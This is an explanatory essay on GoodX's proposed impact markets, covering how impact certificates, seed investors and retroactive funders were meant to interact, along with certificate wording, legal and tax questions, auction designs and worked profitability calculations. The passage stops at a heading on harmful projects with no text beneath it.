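# GoodX's Impact Markets: how impact certificates and retroactive funding were meant to work

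## The market GoodX proposed and how to write a certificate for it

In an impact market, investors fund charitable work at the start, and altruistic funders pay for the results later if they turn out well. GoodX, a small company whose founders began work on such a market in 2021, explained the idea in 2022 with a story about three people. Alice needs money to write a scientific paper. Ivan gives it to her in return for shares in an *impact certificate*, a contract that describes the paper and states who owns which share of any later reward for it. He makes similar deals with many other people and helps their projects where he can. When the paper is finished, Alice and Ivan pitch it to Reto, who has money to give away. Reto loves the result and buys shares at a price that both Alice and Ivan are happy with.

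Alice is the *issuer*, the person or organisation that does the work and creates the certificate. Ivan is a *seed investor*, and Reto is a *retroactive funder*, an altruist who buys only after a project has succeeded. If Alice never finishes, Reto pays nothing and Ivan loses his money. Under *prospective funding*, which is ordinary grantmaking, Reto would have paid Alice before anyone knew how the paper would turn out, so he would have lost the money instead.

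Shares can change hands several times on the way from Ivan to Reto. In another GoodX example, a man plants a tree and sells parts of the certificate while the tree is still a seedling. The price rises as the tree grows, and falls if buyers learn that he planted it on private land without permission.

Reto could simply have given Alice a grant, but GoodX included Ivan because Alice is more likely to know an investor than a funder. The company came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money. GoodX counted only about half a dozen funders in the movement that it would trust, among them Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. Alice probably knows none of them, but she very likely knows somebody with money to invest, because there are so many such people. A funder who has never met her can only go by the success rate of people like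 her, say 10%, while a friend may have good reason to put her chances at 20%. Whether that gap is large enough for Ivan to profit has to be calculated, but without one he has nothing to contribute that Reto lacks.

Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets: The Annoying Details* (2022) considers the same problem from the grantmaker's point of view. Grantmakers have to predict which projects will work, often in fields where they aren't experts. In an impact market, they only have to see which projects did work, which is much easier. It is obvious, for example, that penicillin worked and flying cars didn't. Reto still has to judge how much good a finished paper does, but he no longer has to pick founders. GoodX expected the staff of retroactive funders to be excellent at judging finished work.

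### Where the idea came from

Impact certificates predate GoodX. *Certificates of impact* (Christiano, 2014) proposed that anyone who does something good may declare themselves the owner of a certificate for it. Users of the system should treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed, so they should pay as much for it as they would to make the deed happen. Christiano set two conditions: the people who did the work must issue the certificate, and there must be only one certificate for that work. His proposal already included investors, who could, for example, finance a malaria vaccine and resell the certificate to a philanthropist.

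Christiano and Katja Grace then ran a small trial. *$10k of experimental EA funding* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) offered to spend $10,000 on finished projects in ten rounds of $1,000. Each seller named an asking price, and an auction combined the prices with the buyers' own assessments of impact. The buyers asked sellers to accept an offer only if they would be willing to undo their project's humanitarian effect in exchange for the money. *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) reported eight submissions, ranging from research and translation to party planning, and the buyers stressed that their evaluations were rough. Half the money was still unspent when *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) announced a simplified last round for December, which required only a one-sentence description and a price. Because the buyers paid only for finished work, the trial needed no investors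 and could not show whether they would put money into projects in the hope of a later sale.

GoodX wanted to add the investors. Its team was Dawn Drescher (who also goes by Denis and Telofy, the names on some early texts), Dony Christie and Matt Brooks. *Crypto loves impact markets*, a conference report that Christie co-wrote, credits the three with the earlier work on certificates at impactmarkets.io. In a forum profile, Drescher describes GoodX as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose besides profit) that preferred investments to donations.

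Two long texts from 2022 hold most of the design discussion, and readers sometimes confuse them. *Link Collection*, an annotated list of writing on impact markets, attributes *Toward Impact Markets*, GoodX's main statement of its plans, to Drescher and *The Annoying Details* to Alexander. Alexander, a blogger who was not part of GoodX, wanted to run his own grants programme, ACX Grants, through an impact market, and he worked through the options one question at a time. He calls a retroactive funder a "final oracular funder". GoodX answered him question by question in a long comment, agreeing on many points and disagreeing on others. The first serious disagreement was over what a certificate certifies.

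### What a holder owns

On the traditional view, the buyer acquires the credit for the deed. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Certificate of impact* says the new holder claims credit for the project's impact after the sale. Ben Kuhn took this quite literally in *Explaining impact purchases*. He had sold Christiano and Grace half of the impact of a literature review on donation matching, and he told readers to think of the review as only half as much of a good deed as before.

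There are two reasons to let credit move with the certificate, odd as that sounds. First, each good deed then has one owner and nobody counts it twice, so a philanthropist can treat buying and doing as interchangeable. Second, credit gives people a reason to buy. Alexander imagines a certificate for curing malaria in a whole country on sale for $1, and says he would gladly outbid the others so he could brag about it at parties. Enough buyers with that motive could produce something like a market price.

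Alexander also sees the problem that much of the credit for a deed is information about the person who did it. Suppose a biologist invents an antimalarial drug and sells the whole certificate. Harvard might make her chair of its biology department because the drug shows that she is a brilliant biologist, but it will not offer the post to whoever bought the certificate. In another example, a child in Kenya works hard to build a water pump, and a billionaire then claims to have built it. To reduce the problem, Alexander suggests that founders could sell only the credit for *funding* the project and keep the credit for doing it, or that a norm could let the team sell half the equity and keep the other half as inalienable. He finds good arguments for all of these and does not choose.

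GoodX's certificates conveyed only what it called a "right to retroactive funding", meaning a share of whatever prize money a funder decides to award to the project. Drescher had once used the term "moral credit" but gave it up because some people thought it meant they could get money for holding the contract, while others read different metaphysical meanings into it. GoodX modeled this on an ordinary essay prize. Six people who write an article together can agree to split the prize if they win, without settling what their agreement means morally. On this view, a founder who sells all their shares has still done the work and still gets the recognition, just as someone who sells a successful startup can still say that they started it.

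The choice matters much more to Reto than to Ivan, who wants the money either way. If a certificate conveys no credit, Reto's purchase changes nothing about Alice's paper and gives him nothing to show for it, so his only reason to pay is that future Alices and Ivans will see that he did. That is a good reason for the large foundations GoodX hoped to serve, which it believed cared about their actual effect on the world and not about looking virtuous, but a poor one for Alexander's party guest. To accommodate buyers like him, GoodX let issuers attach further rights to a certificate, such as "bragging rights", provided they worked out how those rights should operate. This flexibility came from the hypercertificate, a technical standard by David Dalrymple with which GoodX wanted its certificates to be compatible. The standard is also used outside GoodX. According to Hypercerts, the project's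 own news page, the research arm of Protocol Labs now saves its grant applications in that form.

### Wording a certificate

If a certificate is a claim on future prize money, a buyer has to know which work the money would be for and who else might collect it. So Drescher and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed that a certificate should be as clear and concrete as possible, and that its issuers should together hold all the ordinary legal rights in whatever produced the impact. Drescher thought these two requirements crucial. She was less sure about two further recommendations, that owners should be able to permanently use up a certificate and that the system should require no change to existing financial markets.

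Alexander's running example is a $1 million project to "cure malaria in Senegal". GoodX replied that this would not work as a certificate on its market and offered a description of a bednet distribution instead.

| What a buyer needs to know | "Cure malaria in Senegal" | GoodX's bednet wording |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Anything that might cure malaria | Distributing 5 million long-lasting insecticide-treated nets |
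| Place | The whole country | The Matam region |
| Dates | None | 1 January to 1 April 2023 |
| Owners | None | The issuing charity 60%, its partner Concern Universal 40% |
| Other possible claimants | No mention | Concern Universal's paid staff, who gave up any claim in their work contracts; the issuer knows of no others |

A charity that works like this would sell scores or hundreds of certificates, one for each distribution, all on the same template. The precision also helps when a project could grow. Alexander worries about a charity that can treat Senegal for $1 million and all of West Africa for $10 million. An investor who believes only in the smaller plan might have his return diluted if the larger one fails. One of Alexander's solutions is to sell separate shares in each plan. GoodX chose this solution because its certificates had to be narrow anyway.

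Setting each contributor's percentage is the part of writing a certificate that takes work. Drescher used the Against Malaria Foundation to illustrate the steps, though she had not spoken to the charity and thought net distributions were too safe a bet to interest investors. In her example, the charity first finds out whether any retroactive funder still wants more distributions. It decides how to divide the certificate among its staff, legal entity, partners, advisers and backers. Then it writes the certificate, negotiates Concern Universal's portion and transfers it, and does the same with a venture capital firm that agrees to pay for the nets. A year later, a funder who likes the outcome buys from each holder separately, and the charity need not be involved in those sales. If contributors cannot agree on fixed shares in advance, they can name an algorithm to compute the shares when the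 certificate is issued.

Some kinds of work are easier to write a certificate for than others. Drescher's favourite example was a paper, because it has authors and anyone can check afterwards that it exists. A certificate for handing out 1,000 vegan leaflets at Barbican Station in London, between stated dates, describes the action just as concretely, but ownership is much less clear. Some people who read the leaflet may take up leafleting themselves and want to sell the impact of that, and their claims would overlap with the original leafleter's. She imagined the leafleter keeping back 10% to appease them, but doubted that it would be enough. Her worst example was a superhero who promises to use his powers to do something for animal rights. Investors can't price a promise that vague, and because it also leaves room for very harmful actions, the vagueness would count against it under the Impact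 Attribution Norm, GoodX's rule for valuing work. A certificate for the whole of a working organisation has a milder version of this problem, because nobody knows what the organisation will do next.

Vague wording also makes cheating easy. Suppose someone runs one fundraiser and issues a certificate for "a fundraiser for Rethink Priorities", a research organisation. Later they issue another, perhaps on a different marketplace, for "a fundraiser at a vertical farming expo". Both descriptions are true of the same event, so two buyers have paid for one piece of work. Once this comes out, nobody can tell who owns what, and bids for both certificates fall. If each certificate had listed the date, venue and organisers, anyone who saw both would have noticed the trick. GoodX expected independent firms to emerge to check for this, some by compiling the certificates issued on every market and others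 by auditing issuers who wanted to prove their honesty. Until such firms exist, buyers mostly have to trust the issuer. Christiano conceded this in 2014, adding that ordinary grantmakers are in the same position.

This precision has a drawback, which GoodX included in its own list of dangers. Investors who want to avoid disputes over what a certificate covers will favour work that is easy to verify, and other work will lose out for reasons unrelated to how much good it does. Quiet lobbying that prevents a pandemic, for example, leaves nothing a buyer can inspect, unlike a paper or a book, and a dozen people may have contributed to it. The rules also burdened honest issuers. Drescher (2023), in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, reported that founders hesitated to issue certificates because they had to define their plans and contributors in some detail and promise never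 to issue an overlapping certificate, which few would do without a fairly strong promise of money. I find it hard to see how GoodX could have relaxed the rules much, though, since they are almost the only protection a buyer has against double selling.

### Wine, securities and tax

GoodX explained this with a comparison from Cotton-Barratt. A winery gets the credit for its wine because the others who had a part in it, including its employees, its landlord, the state and many insects, have given up any claim by contract or custom. Wine can run off or evaporate, and the benefits of a good deed can similarly be lost to the market. But the winery can bottle the wine and sell it, and the full bottle represents the certificate. People can order it in advance, store it and resell it. Eventually somebody drinks the wine, which leaves nothing to trade.

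Opening the bottle stands for what GoodX called *consumption* (others say "burning" or "dedication"), in which an owner permanently gives up the power to sell a share. Drescher's main reason for it was that investors will pay less if they fear that a retroactive funder with large holdings might one day dump them on the market. By consuming its shares, the funder proves that it never will. She was not convinced that a young market needed the mechanism.

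It also had a legal use. The lawyer Alexander consulted held that impact certificates are unregistered securities, meaning investments not registered with the authorities. In the United States, these may be sold to accredited investors, roughly people who earn more than $200,000 a year, so Alexander thought a market could operate there if it screened its buyers. He did not know about other countries. GoodX hoped that if owners could consume certificates, the law might treat them like wine, which people may preorder and resell without it counting as a security. GoodX found this plausible and had talked to lawyers about it, but admitted that it did not yet have full legal clarity. When it ran a first contest in 2022, it told entrants not to take money from investors in advance.

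The comparison with wine seems weakest on consumption, which is where GoodX needed it. Wine has value to the person who drinks it, but a bare right to retroactive funding has value only while somebody may still pay for it, so an owner who consumes it just gives up a claim. If the certificate also carried moral credit, the owner would have something to enjoy. GoodX had good reasons for removing the credit, but this made the certificate look more like a financial instrument.

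GoodX's fallback was to have investors buy company stock instead of certificates. A think tank would incorporate, sell ordinary stock to investors, and then sell certificates for its finished work as simple products. Lawyers had told GoodX that certificates issued after the work was done were unproblematic. But GoodX most wanted to serve independent researchers, who would have had to set up corporations for their blogs.

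By 2023 Drescher had come to a view close to that of Alexander's lawyer. She wrote that certificates could be legally traded in the United States only between accredited investors, that she had found no expert on cross-border trade between them, and that a company that helped them find each other risked breaking broker-dealer rules. Settling the American question alone could easily cost more than $100,000 in legal fees, and the attempt might still fail.

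The two sides were closer on tax. Alexander's lawyer said that certificates would never be tax-deductible, which makes them less attractive than a plain donation. Alexander replied that investors and donors are different people, and that the retroactive funder is the one who really loses, if large foundations benefit from deductions at all. He did not know whether they do. GoodX agreed that nobody should get a deduction for an investment made for profit, but thought consuming a share was different because it is purely altruistic. It sketched a nonprofit that would trade on its clients' behalf and write a donation receipt only when a client consumed a share. Alexander also worried that the authorities might find it strange for a tax-exempt charity to pay venture capitalists, and he knew of no precedent. GoodX suggested looking at how nonprofits such as the XPrize foundation run their large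 prize contests.

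## Selling shares early and working out whether an investor would profit

After writing her certificate, Alice has to decide how to divide it, what to charge, and what happens if she raises too little. Alexander worked through these choices using his example of a $1 million plan to cure malaria in Senegal, for which a retroactive funder eventually pays $5 million. GoodX found the plan's wording too vague for a certificate, but the calculations apply to any project.

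### Dividing the certificate

The simplest sale has one buyer, who pays $1 million for the whole certificate and later collects the $5 million, but the charity has to find somebody with $1 million to risk. Alexander points out that Tesla can raise a billion dollars by selling shares, which people with far less money than a billionaire can buy. The charity could likewise sell 10,000 shares at $100 each, and each share would pay its holder $500 if the project succeeded. Alexander preferred selling shares, and GoodX agreed. GoodX had not considered indivisible certificates except in an early experiment, but would reconsider them if they turned out to be legally easier.

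Selling small shares can leave a project without enough money to go ahead. Suppose the charity needs $500,000 to build a medicine factory and another $500,000 to make the medicine. If investors buy only $400,000 of shares, the charity can't build the factory and the money may be wasted. Alexander proposed an *assurance contract*, under which investors pledge money but pay only if the pledges reach the full amount, as in a Kickstarter campaign. One investor might pledge $400,000 and two others $300,000 each, and the last pledge would make all three binding. Alexander's reviewers noted that venture capitalists manage without such contracts because they can talk to each other. He expected impact markets to have smaller and less experienced investors, who would find the contracts more useful.

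GoodX had no firm plan here. Christie had thought a lot about *dominant* assurance contracts, in which the organiser also pays the pledgers a bonus if the campaign fails, but the company had not made them a priority. In its worked example of a bednet distribution, the charity sets a minimum bid high enough to cover the cost of the nets, which partly serves the same purpose. This is enough when one venture capital firm buys everything on offer, but many small buyers would still need some assurance that the others would buy too.

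GoodX wanted a separate certificate for each stage of a growing project, and Alexander gives an example of how much an early investor can lose without one. Ivan invests $1 million in the Senegal plan because he believes it will work. Other people then add $9 million to extend it to all of West Africa, which Ivan expects to fail. The Senegal plan succeeds and the expansion fails, so the funder pays $5 million for Senegal and nothing for the rest. Ivan owns only a tenth of the shares, so he gets $500,000 and loses half his money. He could have foreseen this, so he would never have invested. If the charity had sold a separate certificate for the expansion, he would have collected the whole $5 million.

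A separate certificate can have its own assurance contract, or none. A charity can do without one if every extra dollar buys another net, since it can use whatever it raises. If it needs $500,000 for a factory in each new country, it can ask for pledges in steps of that size. Alexander's reviewers suggested copying venture capital instead, by selling 10% of the equity in the first round and another 10% in the next. He was nervous about asking inexperienced founders to make such decisions, and one remedy he considered was a standard deal like the one the startup investor Y Combinator offers.

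### The first price

At $100 a share, the charity raises exactly the $1 million it needs. But if everyone knows that the project will be worth $5 million, whoever sees the shares first will buy them all and resell them for, say, $499 each, making almost $4 million just by being first. The charity can't prevent this by charging more, because Alexander's market asks founders to say honestly how much money they need.

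In an auction, the project gets the gain. Alexander was undecided, partly because founders might get rich and some projects have no use for extra money. He also didn't know how to auction thousands of identical shares. One of his ideas was for investors to compete by accepting smaller stakes instead of offering higher prices. For example, one bidder offers $1 million for 25% of the certificate, and another wins by accepting 21% for the same amount. If the funder then pays $5 million, the winner receives $1.05 million, while the founder keeps the other 79% but isn't allowed to sell it. Alexander called this a hack. The winning stake is also this small only because the example assumes the project will succeed. If the project had a 50% chance of success, the same bidder would need 42%.

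Manifold, a company that runs prediction markets, proposed a more conventional auction for the ACX Grants round. Each project issues 10,000 shares, and bidders privately state how many they want and at what price. The organiser then sets the highest price at which all 10,000 shares sell. Suppose the bids are for 4,000 shares at $130, 3,500 at $120, 2,500 at $110 and 3,000 at $100. The three highest bids take all the shares, so the price is $110 and the project raises $1.1 million. A reserve price of $100 would also act as an assurance contract, since the sale would go ahead only if bidders bought every share for at least $1 million.

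Manifold advised against building a place to trade the shares afterwards. Building one would take a lot of engineering, somebody would have to subsidise the trading, and regulators would be more likely to treat the shares as securities. People could instead bet on each project's valuation with Manifold's play money.

GoodX told Alexander that it already had an auction design that solved his problem neatly, but had not built it. The design came from a forum user called A_donor, who described it as the "Awesome Auto-Auction" in a comment under Alexander's post. Investors decide only how much to buy, never whether to sell, and a formula determines who gets the money. All of it goes to the creator until the creator has received the asking price. After that, each payment is split three ways.

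In A_donor's example, a new buyer puts in $1,000. The creator gets 25%, or $250. Another $300 buys out current holders, starting with the oldest, for exactly what they put in. The remaining $450 goes as profit to investors who left the certificate earlier, in proportion to how far each had raised the price. If one had raised it by 20% and another by 10%, they would get $300 and $150.

A_donor considered this design closest to divisible shares with an assurance contract. It also suits projects that grow, because the creator keeps receiving part of any new money. It was meant to let people buy shares and then forget about them, and to spare them hard feelings about selling at a loss. GoodX liked that it rewarded investors who helped the market find the right price quickly. But Ivan profits only if money keeps coming in after others have bought him out, and a quarter of that money goes to the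 creator. Reto therefore has to pay considerably more than Ivan is supposed to earn.

### An auction in which prices only rise

GoodX's own prototype, a program on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, used a different auction. Anyone who bids enough above the last price can take the certificate, whether or not the holder wants to sell, and the issuer receives a cut of the seller's profit. In the bednet example, each bid must be at least 10% above the last and the issuer's cut is 1%. A firm that had paid $500,000 for its shares would have to give them up to anyone who bid $550,000, and $500 of its $50,000 profit would go to the charity.

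Issuers would earn from a certificate's success without having to guess the right moment to sell. But the cut comes out of speculators' profits, so a larger cut means fewer trades, and with few trades, Ivan may not find a buyer. GoodX noted that cryptocurrency exchanges work well with fees of around 0.05%, and feared that even a 1% cut would harm the market. This comparison makes the cut look larger than it is, because exchanges charge their fee on the whole price, while the cut applies only to the profit. The charity's $500 is about 0.09% of the $550,000 sale.

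The issuer's cut is small compared with the value of keeping shares. If a certificate rises from $500,000 to $5 million, 1% of everyone's profits is $45,000. GoodX thought that founders and their collaborators might keep 10% to 30% of an ordinary certificate until they were ready to sell. A 20% share of a certificate worth $5 million is worth $1 million. Issuers who preferred an ordinary market could set their cut to zero.

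Buyers also learn less from prices that cannot fall. In Christie's story about the tree, from Drescher and Brooks's post announcing GoodX's first contest, the price falls when buyers learn that the planter had no permission. In the prototype's auction, the price would stay the same and the current holder would be unable to sell the shares.

### When a deal is possible

However the shares are sold, Ivan will invest only if he expects a higher return than he would get elsewhere. GoodX set out a test for this in *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, an article on its blog. The test starts from the *benchmark return* B, the factor by which Ivan's money would grow over the same period if he invested it elsewhere. If it would gain 30%, B is 1.3.

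Let c_i be what the project costs Ivan and c_f what it would cost Reto to fund it with an ordinary grant. Reto's cost includes the time he spends investigating Alice and the risk to his reputation if he misses something. Ivan's may be lower than the grant if, for example, he buys computing credits in bulk for several researchers. Let p_i and p_f be the chances of success that Ivan and Reto each see, and R the reward for a success. Ivan expects to receive p_i × R, so he needs

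p_i × R > B × c_i, which means R > B × c_i / p_i.

With ordinary grants, Reto would have to fund 1/p_f projects on average to get one success. He will therefore pay at most

R = c_f / p_f.

Some reward suits both of them only if Ivan's minimum is below Reto's maximum. Rearranged, this gives GoodX's test:

(c_f / c_i) × (p_i / p_f) > B.

In words, Ivan's cost advantage multiplied by his confidence advantage has to exceed what his money would earn elsewhere. The test assumes that Ivan receives the whole reward and doesn't mind risk.

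The table applies it with a benchmark of 1.3. The first three projects cost both men $1 million. The fourth is a $10,000 grant that would cost Reto another $10,000 in staff time to investigate, while Ivan already knows the people involved.

| Project | Ivan's estimate | Reto's estimate | Left side of the test | Ivan's minimum | Reto's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with no track record | 20% | 10% | 2 | $6.5 million | $10 million |
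| Bednet distribution | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | $1.37 million | $1.11 million |
| Charity that has succeeded ten times out of ten | 99.5% | 99% | 1.005 | $1.31 million | $1.01 million |
| Small grant | 10% | 10% | 2 | $130,000 | $200,000 |

For the founder with no track record, any reward between $6.5 million and $10 million suits both sides. At $8 million, Ivan expects to get $1.6 million back on his $1 million, and Reto saves $2 million compared with the average cost of a success through grants. The figure they settle on depends mostly on Reto. For the charity with the perfect record, Reto would add only about $10,000 to avoid the risk. Ivan would want at least $100,000 extra even if his benchmark were 10%, so there is no deal.

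The first case is still risky for Ivan, who has an 80% chance of losing everything. Even if he backs ten such projects with independent outcomes, there is an 11% chance that all of them fail. GoodX acknowledged that investors would have to be fairly indifferent to risk or make many investments. Those with some altruism could treat part of the risk as a donation.

Ivan's profit also depends on whether his 20% estimate is right. If Alice's real chance is 10%, he loses money on average at any reward below $10 million, while Reto pays no more per success than before. That is good for Reto, but an investor who judges his friends' projects may well be too hopeful, and a few years of losses would drive him out of the market.

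The test also implies a limit that GoodX didn't calculate. Ivan can't be more than 100% confident, so the ratio of his confidence to Reto's can be at most 1/p_f. If costs are equal, no deal is possible once Reto puts the chance of success above 77% with a 30% benchmark, or above 91% with a 10% benchmark. This agrees with GoodX's looser remark that investors have little room where success rates above 80% to 90% are common.

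The market therefore suits independent researchers and new charities whose work often fails, if someone knows them better than the funder does. It also suits grants so small that investigating them costs about as much as the grants themselves. Established charities usually have a track record, and many have enough money for 18 months or more, so a reward might just replace other funding. GoodX expected them to stay with ordinary grants and saw no harm in that.

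### How many picks have to succeed

GoodX used numbers it said were made up to show Alexander that Reto could save money even if investors and founders did well. With prospective funding, Reto gives $10,000 each to 100 projects, spending $1 million, and gets ten successes. In an impact market, he pays $80,000 for each of ten successes, or $800,000. Founders and investors each get half of every reward, or $40,000. Reto gets the same results for $200,000 less.

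GoodX did not check whether investors would accept these terms, but its figures are enough to work out whether they would profit. Each project costs them $10,000 and each success brings them $40,000, so they need at least 25% of their picks to succeed to break even. Elsewhere GoodX assumes a 20% success rate. At that rate, they would spend $500,000 on 50 projects and receive $400,000 from ten successes. To match a benchmark return of 30%, they would need a success rate of 32.5%.

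If the founders take half the reward, Ivan's advantage over Reto has to be twice as large, so a benchmark of 1.3 becomes 2.6. Success rates of 20% and 10% give him an advantage of only 2. Even if Reto paid his maximum of $100,000 per success, Ivan would get back an average of only $10,000 for each $10,000 he invested.

Ivan could ask for more of the certificate. With a reward of $80,000 and a 20% success rate, he needs $65,000, which leaves the founder $15,000. Or the example could include the value of Reto's time. If investigating a project costs Reto as much as the grant, as *Chaining Retroactive Funders* assumes, Reto can pay up to $200,000 per success, and an even split leaves Ivan a good profit. So GoodX's claim can be defended, but the saving in grant money alone is too small to support it.

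### How long Ivan can wait

Ivan's benchmark grows with every year that Reto waits. *Chaining Retroactive Funders* says that an investor who could otherwise earn 30% a year can wait eight to nine years for the reward. It gets this figure by comparing what each success costs Reto and Ivan. Reto succeeds with one grant in ten and spends as much on staff time as on grants, so each success costs him 20 times the price of one investment. Ivan succeeds with one investment in five and has the same proportion of overhead, so each success costs him 10 times that price. The article subtracts 10 from 20 and calculates how long money takes to grow tenfold at 30% a year, which is 8.8 years.

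But the calculation should use the ratio of what Ivan receives to what he spends, not the difference. He has spent 10 to receive 20, so his money has doubled, and GoodX's own profit test also gives a ratio of 2. Money growing at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years. GoodX never published this shorter limit, but it follows from its assumptions.

Ivan can wait somewhat longer under more generous assumptions. If he knows Alice so well that he spends no time investigating her, his ratio rises to 4 and he can wait 5.3 years. If Reto instead invests his money at 10% a year while he waits and adds the gains to the reward, the original limit rises to about 4.1 years.

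This matters for scientific papers, which GoodX considered a typical product for the market. In its idealised timeline, it takes one to three years to see whether Alice has written and published a paper that people read. Most of the paper's impact is clear after ten years, and after 15 the experts hardly change their minds. Reto would learn a lot by waiting ten years, but Ivan would then need a ratio of almost 14.

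GoodX suggested paying at publication or after the first reactions, about two to three years in. This is barely possible, and it gives Reto little of the saving he wanted. In the $1 million example, Ivan needs at least $8.45 million after two years, and by 2.6 years he needs the full $10 million that Reto is willing to pay.

GoodX proposed a chain of funders to reward impact that becomes clear only later. A cultured meat startup, for example, could promise to use part of the money it raises by going public to buy research certificates from funders it trusts. Reto could then pay Ivan early and resell the certificates years later if the company succeeded. GoodX suggested that if one project in five failed in the meantime, the later buyer might pay 120% of Reto's price. Reto would need 125% to break even, and more to cover the chance that the startup never goes public. But unlike Ivan, he may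 accept a loss if the research was worth funding.

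## Paying for finished work without rewarding harmful gambles

To judge an investment, Ivan needs some idea of what Reto will pay for a success. GoodX wanted Reto to find the lowest price that would get the work done, by announcing a small prize pool and raising it until good work appeared. It didn't expect him to calculate how much good a project had done and pay that amount.

GoodX's example is research on Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can reason about a smarter one. Reto offers $1,000 for progress and receives nothing interesting. He raises the pool to $10,000, with the same result. At $100,000 he receives several interesting submissions and spends most of the money on shares in some of them. Perhaps each submission earns $30,000, and experts conclude years later that it created $30 billion in social benefits. GoodX thought this gap didn't matter as long as the researchers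 were happy with $30,000. It advised funders to keep their own valuations secret, like someone who would pay $1,000 for a used laptop but starts by offering $100.

The search would be slower and less precise than it appears in the example. Each round must give researchers time to find investors and do the work, so three rounds could take years. If the pool jumps from $10,000 to $100,000, Reto learns only that the right size lies somewhere in between. A researcher who has seen the pool grow twice may also hold back a finished paper until it grows again, unless she fears that a rival will submit first.

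Secrecy also makes it hard for investors to plan. Alexander imagines a $1 million malaria project with a 50% chance of success. If the funder pays $5 million for a success, the investor's expected return is $2.5 million. If the funder pays $500,000, it is $250,000, an expected loss of three quarters of his money. The price may depend on which grantmaker handles the case, or on whether the grantmaker's employer rewards keeping costs down.

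Alexander considered several remedies and left the choice to the funders. A fixed rate, such as $1,000 for every life saved, is clear but works only for results that are easy to count, and encourages people to do the minimum that qualifies. A rough price list is more flexible, with perhaps $500,000 for an important insight into AI alignment and $100,000 for a minor one. One of his reviewers suggested that funders go through a list of old grants and publish what they would have paid for each.

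GoodX also doubted that funders could define success in advance. *Toward Impact Markets* asks them to explain their values, take occasional calls from founders and investors, and give a few years' notice before they stop buying. Ivan can learn from this what kind of work Reto wants, but not how much Reto will pay for it. The reviewer's list would give Ivan most of that missing information, but it would also reveal the valuations GoodX wanted funders to hide.

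Once a project has succeeded, Reto can negotiate with each shareholder separately. Alexander feared that a funder with few competitors would play the shareholders off against each other. One alternative he listed came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The funder would announce a valuation and buy any share at that rate. At a valuation of $5 million, anyone with 10% of the certificate could sell it for $500,000. GoodX saw the appeal but chose separate purchases because they were simpler. A standing offer protects small shareholders from hard bargaining, but it comes too late to help Ivan decide whether to invest in the current project, though it can help him estimate what Reto may pay for the next one.

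### Who keeps the gain

Alexander worried that a successful market would make good work much more expensive. A reviewer mentioned an excellent AI safety researcher who earns an ordinary six-figure salary but whose work the big foundations might value at $10 million a year. If the researcher could sell certificates at that value, the foundations would pay more than ten times as much for the same work. If founders usually kept half their equity and sold it after succeeding, every project would cost twice as much.

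GoodX replied that a funder would bid only what it took to attract another researcher. If nobody else of the same quality will do the job for $200,000 a year but somebody will for $300,000, the funder bids $300,000, however much the work is worth to it. If nobody will do it for less than $10 million, the funder has to pay that or go without an additional researcher.

This answer works well for the new researcher but less well for those already working. GoodX admitted that existing researchers might get greedy, and said they could already use whatever leverage they had. But a market would show them what the newcomer earns. If ten researchers earn $200,000 each, an eleventh joins at $300,000, and the other ten demand and get the same rate, adding the eleventh costs the funder $1.3 million a year, including $1 million in raises.

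Alexander worried about projects that everyone already recognised as good, because the funder would pay more for them and get nothing extra. He did not object to investors earning money by choosing projects better than the funder could.

### A prize fund and its crowding problem

Nobody will buy certificates unless they expect a funder to pay for them later. Alexander's original plan for ACX Grants was to commit a fixed sum, say $1 million, and award it after a year. If investors buy $1 million of shares in total, they break even on average, and the better ones profit at the expense of the worse ones. But an investor who buys early can't know how much others will invest. If the total reaches $10 million, investors get back 10% of their money on average.

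Alexander considered capping sales at $1 million. This prevents the unpleasant surprise, but investors still only break even on average, which isn't enough if they could earn 30% elsewhere. To match that return, the cap would have to be about $770,000. He preferred a very large foundation that could afford to buy every good project, or ideally many such funders, so that a change in one funder's priorities would matter less.

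GoodX considered the committed fund the most fundamental solution and was wary of the risks of the more powerful ones. In response to the crowding problem, it argued that early investors buy more shares at lower prices, and that an investor's opinion of what the funder will like matters much more than the total invested. Someone who buys the cryptocurrency Solana because they believe in the technology doesn't lose confidence just because others invest heavily in its competitors.

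The comparison with Solana doesn't work for a fixed fund, because Solana's buyers can bring in new money, while $1 million in prizes stays $1 million however many projects succeed. Buying early helps if later investors want the same certificate, but not if they fund other projects that compete for the same prizes. With $10 million of shares on sale, an investor who wants a 30% gain has to get back 13 times as much per dollar as the average investor.

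### The pot

GoodX also designed a fund that investors themselves would pay into. It was meant for a market with no responsible funders, or with too few to outweigh reckless ones. An expert jury decides which projects have succeeded, and the *pot* then buys shares from people who own part of the certificate and have also bet on it by contributing money. Each holder's part of the purchase budget is

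(value held × amount contributed) / (the sum of the same product for all holders).

*Toward Impact Markets* works through an imaginary bednet distribution by the Against Malaria Foundation. Two of the three holders, a venture capital firm and the charity's partner Concern Universal, own equally valuable shares but contribute different amounts.

| | Venture capital firm | Concern Universal |
|---|---|---|
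| Value of shares held | $792,000 | $792,000 |
| Contribution to the pot | $74,000 | $50,000 |
| Part of the purchase budget | 39% | 26% |
| Payment for shares | $790,000 | $534,000 |

The foundation gets the remaining 35%. If the firm and Concern Universal were the only holders, they would split the budget 60 to 40. The payments aren't pure profit, because the holders give up shares in return. The firm sells nearly everything it owns, while Concern Universal keeps about a third of its shares.

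After subtracting what it paid for the shares and put into the pot, the firm makes roughly $50,000 on $734,000, or about 7%. This is a poor return for a year-long project, even though GoodX made the example favourable by assuming that the firm is certain the jury will approve, sees everyone else's contributions before making its own, and knows the budget. GoodX admitted that it took a while to find numbers that gave the investors any profit.

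The pot also starts with $10 million from an unspecified source. The three holders contribute a total of $174,000 and receive about $2 million. To pay for one such success without outside money, the pot would need the lost contributions from about 11 similar failed projects. GoodX wanted a system that could work without other retroactive funders, but investors as a group can't take out more than they put in unless somebody else adds money.

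GoodX itself listed other weaknesses. Everyone would want to wait until the last second to contribute. Investors would probably have to hold their shares for about a year, to stop them from buying just before the jury's decision, so they would need a higher return. Some investors gain when others contribute less, so they might bribe each other to stay out. Experienced investors might also persuade naive ones to bet on ineffective charities, because losing bets enlarge the pot. GoodX didn't yet know how to stop jurors from trading on what they knew. In June 2022, Drescher wrote that it wasn't the right time to set up the pot.

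### Why harmful projects can be profitable

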